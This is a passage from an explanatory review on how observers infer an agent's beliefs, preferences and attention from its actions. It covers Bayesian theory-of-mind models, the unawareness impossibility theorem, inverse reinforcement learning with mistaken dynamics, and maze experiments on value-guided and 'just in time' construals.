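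The evidence for the full model is weaker for beliefs than for desires. MotionHeuristic, which uses only movement towards or away from each truck, matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, although its predictions fell into two clusters and missed the variation within them. Much of the full model's success also came from distinguishing seven broad kinds of scenario. Within each kind, its predictions had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07) and only a modest one to the belief ratings (0.28).

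Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer than desires because actions reveal them less directly. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it.

Exact planning under uncertainty also becomes impractical as the number of possible worlds grows. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes newer systems that apply the same approach to video and text, including one that uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is under each hypothesis about the agent's mind.

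### Line of sight and checking

An observer can learn about an agent's beliefs from what the agent could see and what it went to look at. The food truck ratings show how people use both.

When the student went straight to the Korean truck, people's ratings did not depend on whether the far spot held a truck or was empty. As the model predicts, they did not conclude that the student disliked a truck he had never seen. This animation is the closest to the example of the commuter who walks past the coffee.

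When he went round the building, they concluded much more. If he found the Lebanese truck there and left it, they could rank his preferences for all three trucks. If he found the spot empty and came back, they could tell that he had hoped for something better than Korean food, but not whether it was Lebanese or Mexican. The strength of their conclusions also changed with the distance he had to walk before he could see the far spot, as it should if a longer walk takes more hope of finding a better truck or a stronger desire for its food.

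Checking is good evidence that an agent wanted something and was unsure whether it was there. When an agent doesn't check, it is hard to infer what the agent wanted or believed. A student who doesn't care for Mexican food goes straight to the Korean truck, and so does one who loves it but feels certain that the Mexican truck hasn't come.

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference, Knowledge*, tested line of sight more directly, with a design adapted from infant research. In their study, 84 people watched videos of an animated agent repeatedly choosing one of two objects. In some videos the agent could see both objects, in others a barrier hid the one it didn't choose, and in a third set the agent saw both before barriers hid one. The agent then chose again with both in full view, and participants rated how surprising its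 choice was.

A switch to the other object surprised people much less if the agent had never seen that object before. Its earlier choices were weak evidence of its preference, because it may not have known there was an alternative. A switch was clearly more surprising when the agent had seen both objects before the barriers went up, so people assumed that the agent remembered what it could no longer see.

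The researchers' model includes a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent knows that an object exists, and it simulates the agent planning in an imagined scene built from what the agent knows. Across 24 pairs of videos, the model's surprise correlated with people's at 0.85, compared with 0.38 for a neural network trained on 360 examples. The neural network showed no sign of taking into account what the agent had seen.

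Line of sight can show that an agent didn't know about an option more easily than it can show that he considered it. If the student had no view of a truck and nobody told him about it, he didn't know it was there. If it was in plain view, he may still have missed it because he was thinking about an exam. The 2011 model allows for this with a fixed chance that the agent fails to notice something visible, which the researchers set at 0.1 to fit the ratings. That chance is the same for every object, however useful noticing it would be. Otherwise the model treats whatever the agent can see as known and considered, so it would usually infer that a student who passed a truck in plain view didn't want it enough.

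### The walker who passes a nearer donut shop

The model built by Evans and colleagues describes more ways for an agent to go wrong. They define an agent by five things:

$$\theta = (p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \alpha)$$

The agent's beliefs are $p(s)$, a probability for each state of the world, such as which restaurants are open. $U$ is its reward function. $Y$ is its type, which determines how it handles temptation. One type doesn't discount later rewards. A naive type discounts them but expects to stick to its plan. A sophisticated type foresees that it will give in, and takes a longer route to avoid the tempting shop. The number $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in softmax choice. For each of these five unknowns, the observer starts by treating every value in a range as equally likely, then updates all five together from the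 agent's path.

In this model, the walker who sets out for the vegetarian cafe but stops at the farther of two donut shops could be a naive agent giving in to temptation. People more often suggested false beliefs or preferences. To compare these explanations, the researchers translated each into a condition on $\theta$. "Didn't know that the nearer shop was open" meant that the walker assigned a probability below 0.15 to its being open. "Likes the farther shop better" meant that $U(D_2) > U(D_1)$, where $D_1$ is the nearer shop and $D_2$ the farther one. They then calculated how probable the walk was under each condition.

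Another 40 people, separate from the 31 who explained this walk, explained one in which the agent takes a longer route to the cafe and passes a closed noodle shop. Some of them said the agent had been heading for the noodles and wrongly thought the shop was open, which the researchers defined as the agent giving a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open. For both walks, the model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations out of four. This is a modest test, but it shows that a belief and a preference can explain the same path about equally naturally.

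The model also shows why temptation ranked lower as an explanation. Temptation requires the walker to value the cafe more than a donut, or there would be no reason to set out for the cafe, but not so much more that the walker would resist the donut. Only a narrow range of rewards meets both conditions, while a false belief about the nearer shop is compatible with many more.

These scores measure only how well each explanation predicts the walk, so an observer still needs a prior for each one.

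In a further experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat at a donut chain twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, and said which it preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers, close to the model's probability of 59%. This suggests that people weren't simply counting visits, since almost everyone would then have answered "donuts". But the experiment doesn't show that most people thought the agent preferred the cafe, because the paper's 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split. That interval should be nearer 14 points, since 7 points is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers.

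### Wrong, unsure and unaware

A commuter may be wrong about the stall, unsure about it, or unaware that such a stall could exist. She may walk past in all three cases, but her behaviour when looking becomes easier depends on which case she is in.

In the food truck example, a student who thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the Mexican truck has come won't walk round the building unless he prefers Mexican food by more than 57 points. If the building had a window one step out of his way, he would look through it before deciding where to go as long as his preference was above 13 points. A student who is certain that the truck hasn't come, or who has never heard of it, has no reason to look, however much he would enjoy the food.

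A student who is certain has considered the Mexican truck and ruled it out. If he gives it a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, so no evidence will change his mind. An unaware student has not ruled the truck out, so a passing remark about it may be enough to send him looking.

An agent can also suspect that it is missing something without knowing what. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) add this possibility to the Markov decision process. Their example is someone new to a video game who thinks only of using the arrow keys, though the game also responds to eye movements. A player who suspects there are other moves can take a special "explore" action, which has some chance of revealing one, while a player who suspects nothing keeps using the arrow keys.

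That chance depends on how many actions are left to find and how long the agent has searched without finding one. It rises with each failure when someone is feeling for the power button on a new phone, because less of the surface is left to check, but it may fall when someone is looking for a proof, because the failures suggest that no proof exists. If the chances are too low, no strategy can guarantee that the agent ever learns to play well, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action is worth. An agent that has stopped exploring may therefore still want an option it hasn't found.

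### Why standard models leave out unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of states, $\Omega$. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be. An event $E$ is the set of states in which a particular statement, such as "there is a free coffee stall", is true. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the agent knows $E$, and $U(E)$ is the set in which the agent is unaware of $E$.

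Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that standard state-space models cannot represent an agent who is unaware of one thing and otherwise normal. They give the example of a man who signs a contract to build a house and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway he has planned. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know about them.

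They ask for three properties, which they call plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection:

- Someone unaware of the stall does not know it is there, and does not know that she does not know.
- She can never know that she is unaware of the stall in particular. In symbols, $K(U(E)) = \varnothing$.
- If she is unaware of the stall, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof is one line, in which $\neg$ means "not":

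$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

Suppose the commuter is unaware of the stall. AU introspection implies that she is also unaware of her unawareness. Plausibility then implies that she does not know that she does not know she is unaware of the stall. But under KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of the stall" is true in every state. Standard models assume that an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so she would have to know this, which contradicts the earlier step. No such commuter can therefore exist in these models.

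Relaxing that assumption doesn't help much. If we assume only that someone who is aware of a thing knows trivial truths about it, such as "if the stall is there, it is there", then an agent who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states to describe the world for both the observer and the agent. If the commuter has never conceived of the stall, the claim that it exists should be neither true nor false in the worlds she imagines. The food truck model also uses one set of states for both. The student's beliefs cover the same list of truck arrangements that the observer uses, so the model can represent him as thinking the Mexican truck unlikely, but not as never having heard of it.

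Economists have since proposed ways around the result. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use a more general state space in which several people can be unaware of different things. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues instead for keeping the standard model and revising the assumption that an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

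The theorem concerns agents who reason about their own knowledge and awareness, so it is less of an obstacle for an observer who only wants to predict where the commuter will walk. The observer can model her as planning in a smaller world with no stall in it, much as Chen and colleagues do with the hidden object. Given the theorem, though, a low probability in the observer's list of possibilities does not fully describe someone who has never thought of the option.

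### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

An agent can know about every object in view and still misjudge what its own actions will do. A driver who doesn't know the road is icy, for example, steers as if it were dry.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. They assume softmax choice, with values that come from the agent's own idea of how the world works:

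$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$T$ gives the agent's beliefs about which state $s'$ will follow action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward, and $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes $T$ is correct and infers $R$. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks where they know $R$ and find the $T$ that makes the agent's actions most probable. They then use that $T$ to infer the rewards in new tasks.

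Observing an agent on one known task isn't enough to infer its beliefs. If a driver is trying to reach a car park, any steering makes sense if the driver believes that every turn of the wheel leads there. The researchers therefore observe the agent on several tasks with different goals, since one set of beliefs has to explain its actions in all of them. They can also restrict the agent's beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce. In simulations, learning the beliefs first recovered rewards that the standard method got wrong. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this.

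They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The inferred beliefs matched a slower game than the real one. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where each player expected a key press to take the craft and chose the action that would really take it there. Players landed successfully more often, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

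This doesn't prove that the players had the inferred beliefs. With the assistant on, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might help any player, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know exactly how the world works but lack the mental resources to plan with that knowledge, and so use a simpler model. Here that counts as inattention, and it would produce the same key presses as ignorance. Their method infers the model the agent planned with, but not whether the agent knew a better one.

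### When the observer is missing something

Sometimes an agent seems to ignore the better option because the observer lacks information that the agent had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, treatment B is better for the rest, and doctors always choose correctly. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the hospital's dataset doesn't record blood pressure. An observer who estimates rewards from this dataset will conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

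The researchers measure how much missing information it would take to make the decisions look right. They first estimate one reward function for everybody from the recorded data. They then hold it fixed and look for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' actions close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much information could be missing, but it doesn't show what that information was.

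They tested the measure on simulated navigation tasks with a known amount of hidden information. The measure was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined which way the agent turned, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined the two turns. The adjustments were concentrated around the places where the agent had to choose.

They also applied it to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, where nobody knows how much is missing. With only the time of each decision available, the measure was 13.7. Adding variables that barely predict treatment lowered it only to 13.6, while using all the recorded variables lowered it to 5.6. This pattern is better evidence for the method than how closely it matched the doctors' actions, which rose from 63% to 89% with all the variables included. The adjustments can use up to 120 numbers for each hospital stay,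 which makes a closer match easy to get.

Any adjustment still needed after including every recorded variable could reflect something the doctors noticed at the bedside. But the method assumes that they chose well. If a doctor never saw a test result, or saw it and left it out of the decision, the choice would also need an adjustment, and the method would treat the doctor's oversight as missing data.

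## Why would a capable planner leave out something it knows about?

A commuter who knows about the free coffee may still plan her walk without it because she can't plan with everything she knows. She also knows the bus timetable, the bakery's opening hours and thousands of other things about her town. Each extra object makes planning harder because its effects can combine with those of everything else.

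In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) argue that people plan with a construal, a simplified representation that contains only part of what they know, and choose it for how useful it will be. They call this value-guided construal. If they are right, what people leave out depends partly on what they value, so an observer can sometimes treat inattention as evidence about their reward function.

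### Scoring a construal

Suppose someone wants to pull a coffee table across a living room. If the construal includes the table but not the couch, the plan is simple and works within the construal, but in the real room the person backs into the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore judge a construal by what happens when the agent carries out the resulting plan in the real task.

In their model, a construal $c$ is a set of cause-and-effect relationships, written $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$. Each gives a probability for every possible result of an action, and the agent multiplies these together to predict what the action will do:

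$$T_c(s' \mid s, a) \propto \phi_1(s' \mid s, a) \times \cdots \times \phi_n(s' \mid s, a)$$

In a maze, for example, one relationship is that pressing an arrow key almost always moves the agent one square, but leaves it in place with a probability of one in 100,000. Another is that an obstacle blocks the squares it covers. Multiplying the two rules out moving onto a blocked square, so staying in place is the only outcome left when the agent tries to enter one. If the agent leaves the obstacle out of $c$, it expects to walk straight through the obstacle.

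The value of representation is then

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan the agent can make with the construal, and $U(\pi_c)$ is the expected total reward when the agent follows that plan in the real task. The mental cost $|c|$ is the number of relationships in the construal, so each obstacle included adds 1 to the cost.

In a small example maze, the goal lies behind a wall. The left route around the wall takes 8 steps and the right route takes 12. Obstacle A blocks the left route just before the goal, and obstacle B stands in a corner that neither route crosses. Each step subtracts 1 from the agent's total, with a discount factor of 0.99, as in the original model.

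| Obstacles in the construal | Plan | Result in the real maze | Mental cost | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go left | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B only | Go left | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A only | Go right | −11.4 | 1 | −12.4 |
| A and B | Go right | −11.4 | 2 | −13.4 |

An agent that leaves A out of its construal walks up to A and pushes forever, which adds up to −100 with this discount. The best construal contains A and leaves out B. The agent then goes right and never comes near A, but it needed A in the construal to know to go right.

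Ho and colleagues assume that people choose construals by a softmax rule, set to strongly favor higher scores. If one construal scores 1 point higher than another, people are about 22,000 times as likely to choose it. To predict how likely someone is to attend to a particular obstacle, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

### What people notice in a maze

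To test the model, the researchers asked people to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. People could see the whole maze, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation for overlooking an obstacle. They also earned a small bonus for reaching the goal without dawdling.

In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. The researchers also split the 84 obstacles in two ways, by whether the model rated them likely or unlikely to be included and by whether their average awareness was high or low. The two splits had a correlation of about 0.52, which is a clear relationship with many exceptions.

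People might have noticed some obstacles only because they steered past them. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. On half the trials, the researchers stopped the maze after two steps and immediately asked people how aware they were of the obstacles, and the model still predicted their answers.

A third experiment, with 156 people, used mazes like the one above, in which a distant obstacle determined the best route. Half the participants rated their awareness. The other half saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to choose the real one, a stricter test than asking people what they remember noticing. The model predicted the first group's ratings and the second group's accuracy and confidence.

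The last two experiments, with 167 and 179 people, recorded attention during planning. The obstacles were invisible until a participant moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones that were relevant according to the model. Strictly speaking, someone who never uncovered an obstacle was ignorant of it, but only because they had chosen not to look.

The researchers also ran control experiments in which participants did not plan. Some people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of crumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The answers from these two groups did not fully account for those of the people who had planned.

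Ho and colleagues then compared their model with ten other predictors. Some came from planners that keep every obstacle in mind but try the most promising routes first. People who planned this way would notice certain obstacles as a side effect of the search. Other predictors measured how close an obstacle was to the start, the goal or the route. The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much each removal worsened the fit, measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that also penalises complexity.

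| Measure | Fit lost without value-guided construal | Fit lost without distance to the route |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 499 | 1,080 |
| Awareness, route planned in advance | 280 | 508 |
| Awareness, mazes with a distant but decisive obstacle | 484 | 72 |
| Recall of position, same mazes | 112 | 6 |
| Uncovering with the mouse, first set of mazes | 292 | 163 |
| Uncovering with the mouse, mazes with a distant but decisive obstacle | 181 | 15 |

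In the first two experiments, an obstacle's nearness to the route predicted awareness better than the model did. The model did much better in the mazes with a distant but decisive obstacle, which are a fairer test because they separate relevance from nearness. The planners that search without a construal added almost nothing to the predictions of memory, though they helped somewhat in predicting which obstacles people uncovered.

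### Habits of simplification

A construal that worked well in the past may not suit the current problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a box of tacks and some matches, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people missed this, though they readily accepted the answer when they saw it. This counts as inattention because they knew a box can hold up a candle but had left that use out of their picture of the problem.

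Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, explain such failures by including a second kind of mental effort. Representing details takes effort, and so does switching from one way of simplifying a problem to another. In two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, people navigated mazes made of notched blocks. Ho writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the notches were of little use at first but could serve as shortcuts in later mazes. People learned to treat the blocks as solid and often kept doing so when a notch offered a better route. A model that included both kinds of effort accounted for their good routes, bad routes and reaction times.

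Suppose two people can both see a notch that saves 3 steps, and both count each extra step as a loss of 1 point. Representing the notch takes 1 point of effort, so someone new to the maze gains 2 points by including it. Someone used to solid blocks also has to make the effort of switching, and if that takes more than 2 points, they do better to ignore the shortcut.

A commuter who has walked to the station the same way for years may overlook a new coffee stall out of habit. An observer who has watched her only this morning can't tell how much of the omission comes from her routine.

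### What stands next to what

Attention also depends on where things are. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the first two maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people. Participants studied each maze for six seconds while looking at its centre, and an eye tracker checked that they did. The obstacles then disappeared, and participants had to solve the maze from memory.

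In the first dataset, people who were more aware of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle, while awareness of the two farthest obstacles predicted slightly less awareness of it. This held after the researchers accounted for the obstacle's relevance, and the new experiment showed a similar pattern. Attention to a relevant obstacle seems to extend to whatever is next to it.

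People's awareness also came closer to the ideal construal when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the screen, left or right. But in three of the new mazes, people tended to concentrate on the wrong side. Some people consistently favoured one side of a maze even when there were relevant obstacles on both.

The researchers added a spotlight to the original model. They calculated each obstacle's relevance, then averaged it with that of its neighbours within three squares. With a plain average, an obstacle with a 0.9 chance of being in the construal drops to 0.4 if its two neighbours are at 0.1 and 0.2. The modified model fitted all three datasets better than the original. In the new experiment, though, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, and the original model fitted the one-sided mazes better.

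Reviewers for eLife objected that the first version relied on people's own reports of awareness and did not show that awareness affected how well they solved the mazes. One reviewer also found it implausible that people would first form the ideal construal and then spoil it by letting attention spill over.

The researchers' reply deals with some of this. In the earlier experiments, awareness ratings correlated at 0.86 with how accurately other people recalled the same obstacles, and at 0.76 with how often people uncovered them using the mouse. The mouse figure is more useful because it comes from behaviour during planning and doesn't depend on memory.

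The new analysis of performance fit the theory less well, because people solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the ideal construal. The researchers suggest that layout may explain this, since one-sided mazes were easier and the original model ignores layout. Nearly everyone also solved the mazes well, so there was little variation to explain. The reviewers were satisfied with the revision, but the researchers left for later work the question of how spatial attention shapes a construal as it forms.

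Attention to one thing can spill over to things near it, so two equally important things can have different chances of entering a plan. A commuter may notice a coffee stall beside a dangerous crossing but overlook the same stall among parked cars.

### Does choosing the best construal require solving the whole task?

Value-guided construal has a deeper problem. To know that she can safely leave out obstacle B, the agent has to know how a plan made without B would turn out in the real maze, which requires a model of the maze that includes B. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and the agent would have to make a plan with each one and test it in the full maze. It would be easier to keep all seven obstacles in mind and plan once.

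Ho and colleagues did this exhaustive calculation on a computer, but they don't claim that people do it. Their theory describes which construal an ideal planner with limited resources would choose, but doesn't explain how anyone finds it. People might learn from experience which kinds of things usually matter, but this wouldn't help much in an unfamiliar task.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a way to build a construal without comparing alternatives. The planner starts with only the goal, its own position and whatever is the same in every maze. It then repeats three steps:

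1. It imagines the next move of its current plan.
2. It looks at the real scene to check whether anything is in the way.
3. If something is, it adds that object to the construal and makes a new plan from there.

Objects also fade from the construal over time, so that the planner may forget an obstacle it dealt with early on.

In the maze with two obstacles, this planner would probably start by imagining the shorter route on the left. Just before the goal it would find A in the way, add A to its construal and plan a route to the right. It would never add B, because no imagined step touches it. The planner reaches the ideal construal after making two plans, without having to work out what would happen if it left something out.

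The Just in Time model fitted the earlier maze data better than value-guided construal did, especially in predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse. Its correlations with that behaviour were 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. For recall, the difference was tiny (0.95 against 0.93) because the two models made nearly the same predictions.

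To separate them, the researchers used a different task, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of bumpers. The ball was sure to hit some bumpers, but they made no difference to which of five zones it landed in. Other bumpers made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal implies that people should remember the bumpers that affect the outcome and ignore the ones that don't. Instead, people were better at remembering the bumpers that the ball was sure to hit, as the Just in Time model predicted. That model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's recall, compared with −0.65 for value-guided construal.

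So the Just in Time model answers the objection, at least for tasks like these, but only if we give up the claim that people find the best construal. If the planner imagines the route on the right first, it reaches the goal without learning about A. Its plan is just as good, but another construal in the table has a higher value of representation.

The answer also depends on the task. In the mazes and the falling-ball task, objects matter only when something touches them, nothing else in the scene moves, and the planner can check the scene by looking at it. A commuter who heard about the coffee yesterday can't check for it by looking at the pavement just ahead. The researchers suggest that people might search memory or imagination much as they search a visible scene, but they did not test this.

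Rewards are also a difficulty for the model. The planner discovers an obstacle when it interrupts an imagined walk, but a coffee stall in a side street wouldn't interrupt the walk. The planner would add the stall only if coffee were already one of its goals, and the model takes those goals as given.

### When an omission is evidence of low value

If attention does follow the stakes, an observer can use Bayes' rule to work out what an omission implies. Let $L$ be the loss from omission, or how much worse the agent's plan turns out in the real task if she leaves the thing out. Including it has a mental cost of 1. With a softmax rule in which one point counts as one unit, the probability that she leaves it out is

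$$P(\text{omit} \mid L) = \frac{e^{-L}}{e^{-L} + e^{-1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L-1}}$$

Suppose the observer thinks that $L$ is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If it is 0, she omits the thing with probability 0.73. If it is 4, she omits it with probability 0.05. Once the observer knows that she left it out, the probability that the stakes were high falls from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.047}{0.047 + 0.731} \approx 0.06$$

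In the earlier coffee example, an observer who assumed that the commuter had considered the stall and walked past also put the chance that she valued the coffee at 0.06. The figures match only because of the numbers chosen for the two examples, but they show that when attention follows the stakes closely, leaving an option out can be as strong a sign of low value as considering it and turning it down. People reason this way when they take a forgotten birthday as a sign of not caring.

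Habit weakens the inference. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias to the value of representation before applying the softmax rule. For instance, a driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice on any road, while a driver from southern California may have learned to ignore it. If $b$ is the strength of a habit of leaving the thing out, then

$$P(\text{omit} \mid L, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L-1-b}}$$

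| Habit of ignoring it ($b$) | Chance of omission if $L = 0$ | Chance of omission if $L = 4$ | Probability of high stakes after an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

With a bias of 5, she would probably leave the thing out whatever the stakes, so the observer learns almost nothing from the omission. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 5 should arrive at 0.35. The omission also raises the probability that she has the bias from 0.50 to 0.71. Banerjee and colleagues try to estimate such biases from behaviour, which is harder when high stakes outweigh them.

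The result also depends on how reliably people choose construals. At the setting Ho and colleagues used for their mazes, someone with no bias would omit something with stakes of 4 about once in ten trillion plans. An observer who believed this would treat a single omission as proof that the stakes were low. That would be a serious mistake, given how often people in the experiments departed from the ideal construal.

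The experiments also support a narrower claim than this inference needs. Every obstacle in the mazes only blocked the way, so the results show that people attend to what affects their route, but not that they attend more to things they care about more. If people plan as the Just in Time model describes, they notice an obstacle because it lies on a path they imagine, whether hitting it would be a nuisance or a disaster. An observer who saw them overlook it would then learn about which paths they imagined, but the observer's estimate of how much they mind hitting it would stay at 0.50.

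### High value, low stakes

Even if the agent allocates its attention exactly according to the stakes, $L$ measures how much the thing affects this particular plan, which can be very different from how much the agent values it.

For a coffee stall, the connection is easy to work out. If the coffee is worth $v$ to the commuter and the detour costs $d$, a plan that leaves out the stall loses

$$L = \max(0,\; v - d)$$

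Suppose the coffee is worth 3 to her. When the detour subtracts 1 from that, $L$ is 2, and without any bias she leaves out the stall with probability 0.27. If the stall moves farther away, so that the detour subtracts 4, $L$ falls to 0 and the probability rises to 0.73, even though she likes coffee as much as before.

A commuter who always chose the best construal would leave out the stall only if $v$ were below $d + 1$. If she had considered the stall and rejected it, the observer could conclude that $v$ was below $d$. In this ideal case, inattention and indifference both set an upper limit on the coffee's value, but the limit from inattention is higher by the mental cost of thinking about the stall. If the detour is long, that limit may be too high to be useful.

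An agent can also leave out something it values because it has no bearing on the plan. If the commuter's mother lives on the way to the station, the commuter may leave the house out of her plan for the walk, because it doesn't affect where she turns or when she has to leave. An observer can't infer from this how she feels about her mother, since the plan includes only what matters for a ten-minute walk.

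The stakes she expects guide her attention, and her expectations may be wrong. If she believes the coffee stall is across the river when it is round the next corner, she has good reason to leave it out of her plan. Her apparent inattention then starts with a false belief, and she may want the coffee as much as anyone else.

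## Can a model infer what an agent left out of its plan, and its rewards as well?

In the last few calculations, the observer already knew that the commuter had left the stall out of her plan. Usually an observer sees only where she walks, and has to infer from that both what she included in her plan and what she values. Rane and colleagues built a model that infers both together. Banerjee and colleagues built one that infers an agent's habits of attention, but only when the observer already knows the agent's rewards.

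### Inferring the construal and the rewards together

Rane and colleagues consider every combination of a reward function $R$ and a construal $\tilde{T}$, the version of the task that the agent plans with. After seeing a path $\zeta$, made up of an action $a_t$ in each state $s_t$, the observer's posterior is

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde{T}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

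The last factor is the softmax probability of each step for an agent who has rewards $R$ and plans as if the world worked as $\tilde{T}$ describes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning fixes $\tilde{T}$ to match how the task actually works.

In their example, Alice wants a coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, and she will walk any distance to the bakery if she thinks she can get in. Sometimes the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way to reach it is to cut through an unlocked building. If Alice doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant.

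The researchers turned this into mazes made of notched blocks, like the ones Ho and colleagues used to study habits of simplification. A pink square and a yellow square were the two goals, the blocks represented buildings, and the notches represented gaps that people could walk through. Four simulated walkers, one for each combination of preferring pink or yellow and using or ignoring the gaps, each went through three mazes. One maze had an open route to the pink goal, but in the other two the only way to reach it was through a gap. The walker who preferred pink but ignored the gaps therefore went to pink once and to yellow twice.

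An observer could interpret those three choices with a small calculation. Suppose that a walker goes to the goal she prefers 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that all four combinations are equally likely beforehand.

| Walker | Chance of choosing pink in the open maze | Chance of choosing yellow in each enclosed maze | Chance of all three choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
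| Uses gaps, prefers pink | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Uses gaps, prefers yellow | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Ignores gaps, prefers pink | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Ignores gaps, prefers yellow | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

An observer who assumes that everyone uses the gaps considers only the top two rows and is 95% sure that she prefers yellow. If she uses the gaps, at least one of her choices was a slip, and one slip that led her to pink is more likely than two that led her to yellow. An observer who considers all four rows is 91% sure that she prefers pink, because a walker who prefers pink and ignores the gaps would make all three choices without any slips.

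More enclosed mazes would make the first observer more confident in the wrong answer. After one open maze and five enclosed ones, the first observer would put the odds in favour of yellow at about 130,000 to one, while the observer who allows for ignored gaps would still be 91% sure of pink.

The open maze reveals the walker's preference because she can reach either goal without using a gap, so her choice depends only on which goal she prefers. In the enclosed mazes, a walker who ignores the gaps goes to yellow whichever goal she prefers, so those choices don't reveal her preference. An observer who had seen only the two enclosed mazes would put the probability that she prefers pink at 0.35.

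The result also depends on how many walkers ignore the gaps. If only one in twenty did, the probability of pink after all three mazes would be 0.52.

Unlike this calculation, the full model also uses the walker's route. A walker who goes around a block when a gap would have saved her several steps is probably ignoring the gaps, even if both routes lead to the same goal.

In the researchers' simulations, the joint model and the reward-only model did about equally well when the walker used the gaps. When she preferred pink and ignored the gaps, the reward-only model gave a confident wrong answer and the joint model gave the right one.

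### How costly the mistake can be

A wrong inference about rewards does harm when someone acts on it, for instance by bringing Alice a coffee from the restaurant. In the earlier example, the upper limit that Rane and colleagues give for this harm was 90 times the mismatch. Their limit rests on a theorem that Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*.

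In their setting, an expert and a learner act in different environments, and the learner tries to end up in each state as often as the expert does. In one of their examples, an action always takes the learner to a good state, worth 1 at every step from then on. The same action takes the expert there only, say, 90% of the time, and otherwise leads to a bad state worth −1 at every step from then on. To match the expert, the learner deliberately goes to the bad state 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 when it could have earned 9.

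The loss of 1.8 is a tenth of the theoretical limit, which is 18 for this mismatch. Both papers call the limit tight, but this example shows only that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch.

The theorem also doesn't quite fit a person who plans with a construal. The expert in the theorem lives in a different environment, but a driver who leaves ice out of her plan still has to drive on it. For her, the same argument gives a guaranteed limit that is twice as high, because her plan may do worse on the real road than she expects and the best plan for the real road may do better than anything she thought possible.

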